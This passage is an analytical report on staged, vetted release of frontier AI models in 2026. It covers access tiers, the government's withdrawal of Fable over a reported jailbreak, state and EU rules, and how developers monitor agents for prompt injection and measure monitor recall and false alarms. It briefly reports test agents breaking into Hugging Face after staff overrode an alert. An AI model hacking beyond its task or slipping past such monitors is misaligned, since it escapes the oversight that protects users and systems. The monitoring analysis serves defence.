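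Approval usually covers work on an organisation's own systems. To use the model for clients, a security firm needs separate permission for each service, and its own staff must operate the model and review the results. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the less restricted model themselves. Without this rule, an approved firm could sell access to customers Anthropic had turned down.

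Some uses remain forbidden at every tier, including extortion, election interference and attacks that cause physical damage. Approved users may get unnecessary refusals because Anthropic is still adjusting the safeguards for each tier.

By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from Fable and Mythos for 30 days to look for misuse. When it introduced this policy in June, it said it would not train models on the data and would log every time an employee looked at it. Keeping the records helps because an attacker could split an operation into dozens of small questions that each look harmless, and only someone who sees them together would notice the pattern.

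Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. An unapproved client service is grounds for removal, and an organisation that exceeds its seat limit in the developer console loses the program's access in every group until it is back within the limit. These sanctions can take effect quickly, but users keep any exploits they have already saved.

### Using Mythos without talking to it

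Many defenders want a list of flaws to fix and don't particularly need direct access to a model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a separate route for them. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can choose a code repository in Claude Security. Mythos scans the code in the background and returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. By November, the product ran on Mythos 5.2.

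Anthropic argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards something harmful. In Claude Security, nobody can ask Mythos to turn a flaw into an exploit. The company is also helping security firms build Mythos into their own products on the same principle.

The argument is sound, but a description of an unpatched flaw also helps an attacker, who could work out how to exploit it with another model or by hand. Anthropic says the product is for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project into their own repository, and then it may be hard to tell the maintainer from an attacker. This gap has mattered less since September, when Anthropic let the public version of Fable search for flaws too. Claude Security's restrictions mainly make it harder to go from knowing about a flaw to exploiting it.

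### OpenAI's programs and the Astra launch

OpenAI has a similar program called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who enrolled in it before applying to Anthropic's program, compares the two in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. OpenAI later offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model version for security work, and Daybreak, a program for defenders.

OpenAI first gave access to GPT-6 Astra to organisations in the Daybreak program, on 3 September 2026. Pro, Enterprise and Business Premium users got access on 4 September, and other users after that. Sam Altman apologised for the "messy" rollout.

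A one-day lead is too short to help defenders much, since they may need weeks to fix a serious flaw and get customers to install the update. The difference in safeguards mattered more. A Pro subscriber who got Astra on 4 September had the same underlying model as the first small group of testers, but with stricter limits on security work. OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced cyber abilities beyond that group through a level called Daybreak Blue.

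OpenAI tested Astra's ability to write exploits with the Daybreak Blue settings, so the published scores measure what a vetted defender, rather than an ordinary subscriber, could do with the model. They are still the right scores for judging the danger if someone stole a Daybreak account or found a way around the public safeguards.

OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts that it considers higher risk. It warned that all users should expect more interruptions than it ultimately wanted, including in work with no obvious connection to security. If the monitor for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops.

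For biology, OpenAI requires applicants to verify their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for their organisation, and to show that their research fits the institution's mission. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits access to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, and acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards make work difficult for some legitimate researchers. A biologist at a small laboratory without such an agreement would be excluded regardless of the quality of the research.

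### The case for letting defenders go first

Software companies can fix flaws before criminals find them only if they get the tools first. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, some possibly without safeguards. If so, withholding the model from everyone would have wasted the time defenders had, while releasing it to everyone without safeguards would have given attackers access at the same time as defenders.

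Early access helps defenders much less if flaws are found faster than maintainers can fix them. Anthropic reported that Glasswing members had found large numbers of severe flaws, but that checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic seems to have recognised the problem, since it put $35 million in credits towards open-source security in August, with a focus on patches.

Vetting also lets developers distinguish between users whom better classifiers can't tell apart. A criminal and a security tester hired by the target may ask for an exploit in exactly the same words. If every user gets the same safeguards, the developer must either help the criminal or refuse the tester. Vetted access lets the developer treat them differently. This is probably the strongest reason to have different safeguards on one model, and it would remain valid even if defenders got no head start.

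### Large firms and small ones

The first Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world. Some, such as Google and Microsoft, sell their own AI products, and several sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. The partners received free credits and early experience with a model that their smaller rivals could not use.

Even so, if Anthropic could choose only 50 organisations, it made sense to start with those that maintain operating systems, browsers and cloud services, since fixing a flaw there protects everyone who uses the software. A small company gains more from a safer version of Windows or Linux than from permission to search its own website for flaws. Anthropic also included open-source groups, which have little money but maintain code that much of the industry depends on.

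That justifies giving the first group early access more than it justifies a permanent advantage. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. Glasswing's 200 or so members were at most about 0.2% of that number. The October program partly corrects this with a fast route for individuals, but independent penetration testers still can't apply for Red Team Access on their own, whatever their record.

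### Who decides, and on what grounds

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself and published no standard by which outsiders could judge the selection. The October version of its later *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) guide gives clearer criteria. Anthropic says it considers whether it can confirm an organisation's identity, whether someone could divert the abilities to another use, and whether the law where the organisation operates could force it to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

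These concerns are reasonable, but politics can also affect who gets access. The US government takes part in every decision about Specialized Access, and at first Anthropic could offer Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. A European power company may face the same attackers as an American one but wait longer for the same tool. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to include more organisations abroad.

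Refused applicants can reapply after seven days and submit better evidence. The guide lists no way to appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. Telling applicants in detail why they failed would show impostors what to fake, but an independent reviewer, similar to the neutral release board that the 2021 Stanford report suggested, could see the reasons in confidence. Security researchers would then have less reason to fear losing access for criticising Anthropic.

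### Stolen, shared and false identities

An identity check establishes who applied for an account, but someone else may use it later if the applicant shares the password, has it stolen or leaves the company. Limits of 75 and 25 users at the upper tiers make this easier to control. Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation, including those who don't work on security.

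Anthropic's rules about API keys address theft. A key works like a password for software, and programmers sometimes leave one in public code by mistake. Keys for Defense Access expire within seven days, so a thief can use one for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will ban keys for Defense Access and require phishing-resistant logins, as it already does for the two higher tiers.

False identities are a realistic threat too. Anthropic says distillation campaigns often use thousands of fake accounts. Requiring a photo ID and a selfie makes each false account much harder to create, and requiring a company's public record makes it harder still. But a government intelligence service can produce real documents and a functioning company. Vetting therefore protects better against ordinary criminals than against the attackers with the most resources.

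Monitoring should catch some of those who get through, but its coverage is uneven. Organisations already exempt from data retention can use the program for internal work without Anthropic keeping their prompts. They may then have the fewest safeguards and leave the fewest records. Anthropic's planned replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will run automated checks on data that stays in the customer's storage, and by default the customer's staff will review anything flagged. That protects trade secrets and should work well against a rogue employee, but it would do little if the organisation itself were dishonest.

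### Honest users who remain blocked

Every program of this kind gives less access to people it hasn't vetted. A student who wants to learn how exploits work has no employer to vouch for them, and a retired virologist has no institution to do so. Either could use the fallback model, which is much better than nothing. But Anthropic took almost two months to narrow a biology classifier that blocked medical questions, and professional biologists waited longer for a program they could join.

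Anthropic answers that it would otherwise have had to hold Fable back from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. This is convincing for most users, because biologists lost little compared with having no Fable at all, and programmers and accountants gained a better model. The argument would weaken if companies came to treat a rough first safeguard as good enough. They have little financial reason to improve it, since blocked users are a small minority and neglecting them loses little revenue.

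### A proposal for proportionate tiers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the proposal for tiers run by regulators, starts from a similar principle, that access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, autonomous and dangerous. It has three tiers. Anyone, including anonymous users, could use systems for learning. Systems for research and development would require more identification as they became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems, for approved purposes and with full records of their use.

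A system's tier would depend on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. If these factors pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply, so a company couldn't move a powerful model into the learning tier by describing it as a tutor.

Under these rules, Fable 5.2 would probably belong in the top tier. The proposal rates autonomy from 0 to 4, and the two highest levels cover systems that act for long periods with delegated authority or start other agents. Anthropic says Fable can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand agents. Yet anyone with a paid Claude subscription can use it, because Anthropic restricts only the dangerous subjects.

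The proposal's approach is safer if classifiers fail, since an unvetted attacker would never reach the model, but it is far more restrictive. If applied strictly, the autonomy scale would also push personal agents such as Muse and Dots towards the top tier, and most of the public would lose access to them. For agents already in wide use, restricting particular abilities seems more practical, as long as the classifiers keep withstanding serious attempts to bypass them.

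The two approaches also differ in who is in charge. *MAIAM* considers leaving the tiers to developers, who can act fast but lack independent checks, or to legislators, who have authority but act slowly and set coarse rules. It prefers an independent body that would publish the criteria for each tier and audit developers' evidence. The published criteria could give refused applicants a public standard to point to, which they don't have now. The body would also have to work quickly, because a security team in the middle of an attack could not wait months for a decision. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days.

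## Government review and ordered withdrawal

Until June 2026, US developers decided almost alone when a model moved from one stage to the next. That month, the federal government invited developers to share their most capable models before release. Ten days later, it issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off two models it had just launched.

### The June executive order

US officials had examined unreleased models before. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports a similar agreement with those three companies, under which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation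 (CAISI) would lead the tests.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar order out of concern that it could weaken America's technological edge (PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026)). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives security agencies the main role. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".

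The order then describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with the government to select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports, including the one by PBS, described them as a period before public release. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March, partners could have it by 31 March and the public would get it some time after that. The order therefore describes a staged rollout to three groups but sets a time limit only for the first stage. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a single weekend and still comply.

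The order gives the government no power to stop a release it finds dangerous. It states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing or new statute.

The change of agencies also affected what outsiders could learn. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the order spread the testing among several security agencies instead of giving CAISI the central role. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, but it has far less practice explaining its findings to the public.

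### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations. The administration had tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and can apply inside the country as well as at the border. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company would need a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, whether in the United States or abroad. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

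CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown, so Anthropic could legally have kept serving American citizens. But VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* reports that the company could not reliably apply a nationality rule in real time. A payment card or an internet address may show where a customer is, but neither is good evidence of citizenship. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

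Nationality was a strange basis for the restriction, because the government was worried about a jailbreak, which works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Officials probably chose this rule more because they had the legal power to impose it than because it matched the danger.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, a major supplier of Anthropic's computing power, who had identified a possible jailbreak in Fable. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the matter with US officials, but as a broader concern about powerful models.

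Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which would work on only a few kinds of request. The company argued that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what this method unlocked, and that security teams used those abilities every day. It also argued that because no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, recalling every model with a narrow one would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

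ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, as saying that almost nobody in the field saw a factual basis for the action. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found that any risks were also present in other public models, including Chinese ones.

The Center for AI Safety was more sympathetic to the government's position. Anthropic itself had judged the model without safeguards too dangerous for general release. If people could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, the public would in effect have that model. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, made much the same point and added that Anthropic, which had lobbied hardest for governments to take AI dangers seriously, bore some responsibility for any overreaction.

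Whether the emergency halt was defensible depends on how much of Mythos's hacking ability the jailbreak exposed. If it exposed most of it, a halt was defensible even with incomplete evidence, because an attacker could do serious damage in a week. The public evidence suggests instead that the jailbreak exposed only what GPT-5.5 would do anyway, in which case the halt added almost no safety. Stamos had seen an analysis of the research, and the government offered no details to contradict it. But officials may have had classified reasons for the halt.

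On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide on 1 July. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, puts the outage at 18 days.

Anthropic had to make security commitments before officials would waive the licence, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, reported that Anthropic also added safeguards against cyber misuse. The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) noted that some routine coding requests would now go to the fallback model, so the settlement also disadvantaged programmers with no interest in hacking.

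The government could reverse this launch only because Anthropic hosted the models and had not published their weights.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it offered only a limited preview that day. Sam Altman had spoken with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the release two days earlier.

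ABC News reported that the administration had approved about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that it had shared the participants' names with the government. The company said it did not believe this kind of process should become the "long-term default" and that it expected broader access within weeks.

OpenAI also justified the phased release on safety grounds, saying that Sol did not cross its risk threshold but might create unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. This was a fair concern, but Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and blamed it on the government's request, so OpenAI apparently did not think the concern ruled out an open launch.

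The administration cleared the model for a broad launch by 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI then began its public rollout. A 12-day preview with 20 customers is long enough for a government laboratory to run tests and for a few defenders to look for flaws, but it is too short and too small to show how millions of people will use an agent.

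The restriction also did not limit OpenAI's own use of Sol, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face that July came from the company's internal tests.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and chose not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials went through it with companies at staff-level meetings on 4 August, and that only participants would see the details. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

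A company outside the process therefore can't read the rules it might have to follow. Allied governments also didn't know whether they could qualify as trusted partners. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do well on published questions and an attacker could learn what the NSA worries about. These reasons don't obviously apply to deadlines, eligibility or a way to contest a decision.

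Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group says it wants to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority supports it, and describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers do not release their code. If that is right, the review leaves out open-weight models, for which a check before release would be most valuable because nobody can recall them afterwards.

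Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported in mid-September that the suit had led the government to hand over 132 pages of records, but thought they revealed the framework only "very partly". The government then declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement with the group that month (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

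Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October in which the government withheld 30 records, totaling 60 pages, but disclosed some information about them in an index. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, almost all emails, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

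Those 28 messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished and continued afterward. The first message came the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, and the period also includes the launch of GPT-6 Astra, though the index doesn't mention any models by name. The government says the lists come from confidential customer lists and that disclosure could gravely damage national security. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

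### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control to which the companies agreed:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
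2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the others.

The accord covers training as well as deployment, so unlike the June order, it addresses the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue despite an alert. An internal team responsible for checking such decisions might have objected, but a board committee that meets every few months would have been too slow.

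The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, and nothing in the four layers commits a company to previewing a model, limiting its first users or waiting between stages. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start". The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

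### Whether the result is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the voluntary framework is a licensing system in practice. Conner makes the full argument in an article for the center. In *The Many Open Questions*, a shorter article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and who can see it.

The argument depends on how the steps work together. The administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. It used export controls against Anthropic, which had gone ahead with a release that officials tried to stop. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a restriction it disliked and waited for clearance. No law required this, but after Fable, OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

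Critics with different politics reached the same conclusion. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto involuntary approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the fact.

Conner also worries about favouritism. With secret rules, an administration could let one political party's organisation use a new model before an election and keep it from the other, or delay one company's release while approving a rival's. These cases are hypothetical, but the concern has some basis because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

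"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of June and July 2026, when two leading developers could not offer their newest models to the public until officials agreed. The evidence for later models is weaker, because the index shows only that officials continued to clear early partners, not that they had to approve each public launch.

The first argument for government review is that company frameworks leave the developer to judge a product it wants to sell. If the developer judges wrongly, much of the damage falls on hospitals, banks and power companies that had no part in the decision. The Congressional Research Service compares advanced models to technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and aircraft electronics. Testing a model before release may reveal weaknesses or ways to abuse it while there is still time to address them. The government can also involve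 defenders early, and it may know about threats that a company can't see.

The Congressional Research Service also identifies gaps. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find problems. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about many companies' models would also attract spies.

Most of the critics accept that a government needs some power of this kind. Conner thinks the action against Fable may even have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. That arrangement seems better, because officials could still act within hours, as they did on 12 June, but would then have to defend the evidence before a judge. The benchmark could stay classified, since courts already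 handle secret material in other national security cases.

### What state laws require at release

State laws on frontier models are legally binding. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have passed such laws, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises both states' rules, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers Illinois's audit requirement.

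| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

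SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it. A system card can serve as this report. Because developers can publish the report and open the model to everyone at the same time, the law doesn't guarantee the public any time to read the report before launch.

None of the three laws requires a preview, a cap on early users or a waiting period. California's comes closest because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promised in its framework to begin every release with a limited group, breaking that promise could violate the law. The company could still change the framework if it published the new version and its reasons. This makes public promises more reliable, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to keep them vague.

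### Legal duties and voluntary delay in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Their developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not require developers to obtain approval before launch or to release a model in stages.

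The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists staged release among possible safety measures. For example, a developer could limit access to vetted users at first and widen it as monitoring results come in. A developer that found a serious risk would have to reduce it, and a staged release might be the easiest way, but the developer can choose the method.

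It is hard to blame the AI Act alone for agents arriving late in Europe, because OpenAI also delayed some of them in Switzerland and the UK, which are outside the EU. Data-protection law is a more plausible cause, since the EU, Switzerland and the UK have similar rules and an agent that reads a user's email handles a lot of personal information. But the law may require an assessment before launch without setting how long it takes. Part of the wait therefore depends on when a company chooses to do the legal work, and a company that prepared earlier could launch in Europe earlier.

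US government decisions caused some of the delays in Europe. The June directive cut off every European user of Fable, and Anthropic could at first offer Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. On 1 June, the day before Trump signed the executive order, the European Commission confirmed that it had reached its own agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos (PPC Land). Eleven days later, the US directive barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5.

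## What monitoring during a preview can detect

A preview is a developer's first chance to see what happens when thousands of people connect a model to their email. Government reviewers and the company's own testers can't see this because they work with the model before most people have used it. What the developer learns depends partly on its monitors and partly on how many tasks its users run.

### From a user's session to a changed safeguard

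In Operator, a separate monitor checked the screen for prompt injections, such as an instruction planted in a running-shoe page to send the user's home address to a stranger. If the monitor detected a possible injection, it paused the task until the user chose whether to continue.

Developers also have to watch for malicious users. OpenAI runs fast classifiers on conversations with GPT-6 Astra to find those about biology or cybersecurity. A slower model then checks these conversations and blocks answers that break the company's rules. Another monitor checks for signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions, for example by making destructive changes the user didn't ask for. This monitor can pause a task, but it runs alongside the agent, and OpenAI warns that the agent may do harm before the monitor reacts.

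When an account's flags pass a set threshold, OpenAI may review the account more closely, first with software and sometimes with staff. It may then add monitoring, make refusals stricter, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or ban the account. Businesses that build on the API can label each request with an identifier for the customer behind it, so OpenAI can act against one customer without cutting off the rest.

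A ban stops only one person, so to protect everyone else, the developer has to turn the incident into a test and then change a safeguard. Operator's tests already included jailbreaks that OpenAI had found in real ChatGPT conversations. For Astra, the company reran old jailbreaks to check that none had started to work again, and it used examples from real conversations in the model's safety training. Anthropic similarly planned to use attacks from real browsing in its Chrome pilot to help train both Claude and the classifiers that detect attacks.

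Developers can update a filter much faster than they can retrain a model and check it for other faults. After a red-teaming session found new attacks on Operator, OpenAI raised its monitor's recall, the share of attacks the monitor flags, from 79% to 99% in one day. Anthropic expanded the Chrome pilot from 1,000 to 10,000 users after three weeks, which is plenty of time to update filters but not much to produce a new model.

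### What privacy rules keep out of sight

To monitor an agent, a developer has to process a record of someone's work, which may include medical letters or a client's contracts. Some of OpenAI's customers therefore have agreements that the company won't retain their data. Its monitor still checks their requests, but OpenAI can't always explain in detail why it stopped a task.

Some API customers send requests with nothing to link one to the next. OpenAI's monitor checks each of these requests but can't reconstruct the whole task or pause it automatically. This is a serious gap for agents, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to a harmful task.

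Anthropic's default retention period for Fable and Mythos is 30 days, so an investigator who hears about an attack six weeks later may find no record of it.

Privacy choices also affect which conversations a developer can learn from. OpenAI's research on forecasting failures used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. People who handle sensitive material are probably more likely to refuse, so developers may have the least data on uses where mistakes would do the most damage. Privacy limits are still worth having, because a permanent archive of users' screens would attract thieves.

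Better access to data wouldn't solve every monitoring problem. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models in general are becoming harder to oversee.

### How developers measure prompt injection

Developers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that get the agent to do what the attacker wants. The rate depends on the agent, but also on who wrote the attacks and how many attempts they had.

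OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The model fell for 62% with no protection, 47% with only written instructions to guard against attacks, and 23% in its final version. OpenAI's staff reviewed the remaining failures and found only one that seriously worried them, which the monitor caught. The 23% therefore overstates the danger from those attacks, but the test used only old attacks, so it doesn't measure how the agent would handle new ones.

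For the Chrome pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios and let Claude act without asking for approval. New safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate", while noting that Anthropic advised against using the extension without approvals. His description seems fair for an agent that reads emails from strangers, and the rate is a good reason to have started with only 1,000 people.

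By November 2025, Anthropic was using an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The company tested old and new safeguards on several models, so the effects of the model and the safeguards can be separated. With the old safeguards, 10.7% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.6% against the newer Opus 4.5. With the new safeguards, the rates were 2.0% for Sonnet 4 and 1.4% for Opus 4.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from the safeguards, which a developer can change quickly during a preview.

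The table gives results from 2026. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from OpenAI and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| System | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks, hidden in material the agent reads | 3.77% |
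| GPT-6 Astra | The same type of test | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | None |
| Dots, running on Astra | 16,600 malicious emails across 100 simulated runs | None |
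| Dots, running on Astra | 2,638 attempts by an attacker that revised its emails after each attempt | None |

In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark. OpenAI's and Anthropic's Gray Swan results may come from different sets of attacks, so they aren't a safe basis for ranking the two companies. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in a test environment, not the chance of a breach in real use.

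Astra's two scores differ by more than the number of attempts can easily explain. At a 0.21% success rate per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but Gray Swan estimated 8.5%. Gray Swan's attacks were probably stronger, or some of its scenarios were much easier to exploit than others.

A score of zero doesn't rule out successful attacks either. If each of the 129 browser scenarios counts as one independent trial, the result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The 16,600 emails seem to support a much lower limit, about one in 5,500, but the same automated system wrote all of them. Human red teamers found weaknesses in Dots, and OpenAI changed its rules on confirmation in response. OpenAI said the remaining attacks usually took a lot of preparation and were often hard to reproduce. Anthropic has found that people are consistently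 better than automated systems at inventing new attacks.

### Why most alarms are false

Operator's monitor flagged all but one of 77 prompt injection attempts from red-teaming sessions, a recall of 99%. It also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 normal screens, or 0.34%. OpenAI reported a precision of 90%, meaning nine in ten flags in its test were real attacks. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, and they are presumably much rarer in ordinary browsing than in that test.

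Suppose one screen in 10,000 contains an attack, which is only a guess. The monitor will almost certainly catch that one, but it will also flag about 34 of the 9,999 normal screens. Only one flag in 35, or about 3%, is then real. In general, if *b* is the share of screens with an attack, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

| Screens with an attack | Share of flags that are real |
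|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.03% |

A precision of 3% may be acceptable if a flag only pauses the task, but it would be far too low if each flag led to a ban. A slower, more careful second check helps with this. If it kept 99% of the correct flags and dismissed 99% of the false ones, precision would rise from 3% to about 75%, provided the two checks didn't tend to make the same mistakes.

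In a task with 50 screens, a false-alarm rate of 0.34% per screen gives about a 15% chance of at least one brief, needless pause, if the errors are independent. Users who get used to false alarms may click past a real alarm, as many do with confirmation prompts.

In a small preview, people can read every flag. If 1,000 users each ran 30 tasks of 50 screens, the monitor would raise about 5,000 false alarms and 150 real ones. At two minutes per flag, reviewing them would take about 170 hours, which a small team could finish in a week or two. With ten million users, the review would take about 1.7 million hours, so the developer would have to leave almost all of it to software.

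The measured recall is also uncertain. One miss in 77 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 7%, even if future attacks resemble the old ones. The monitor's recall had been only 79% on the new attacks that OpenAI's red teamers found, so it may at first catch a much smaller share of a new kind of attack than its published score suggests.

### How rare a fault a preview can show

If a fault has probability *p* of occurring in any one task, the chance of seeing it at least once in *N* independent tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A preview with 1,000 users doing 30 tasks each covers 30,000 tasks. It has a 95% chance of showing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, but only a 3% chance of showing one that occurs once in a million.

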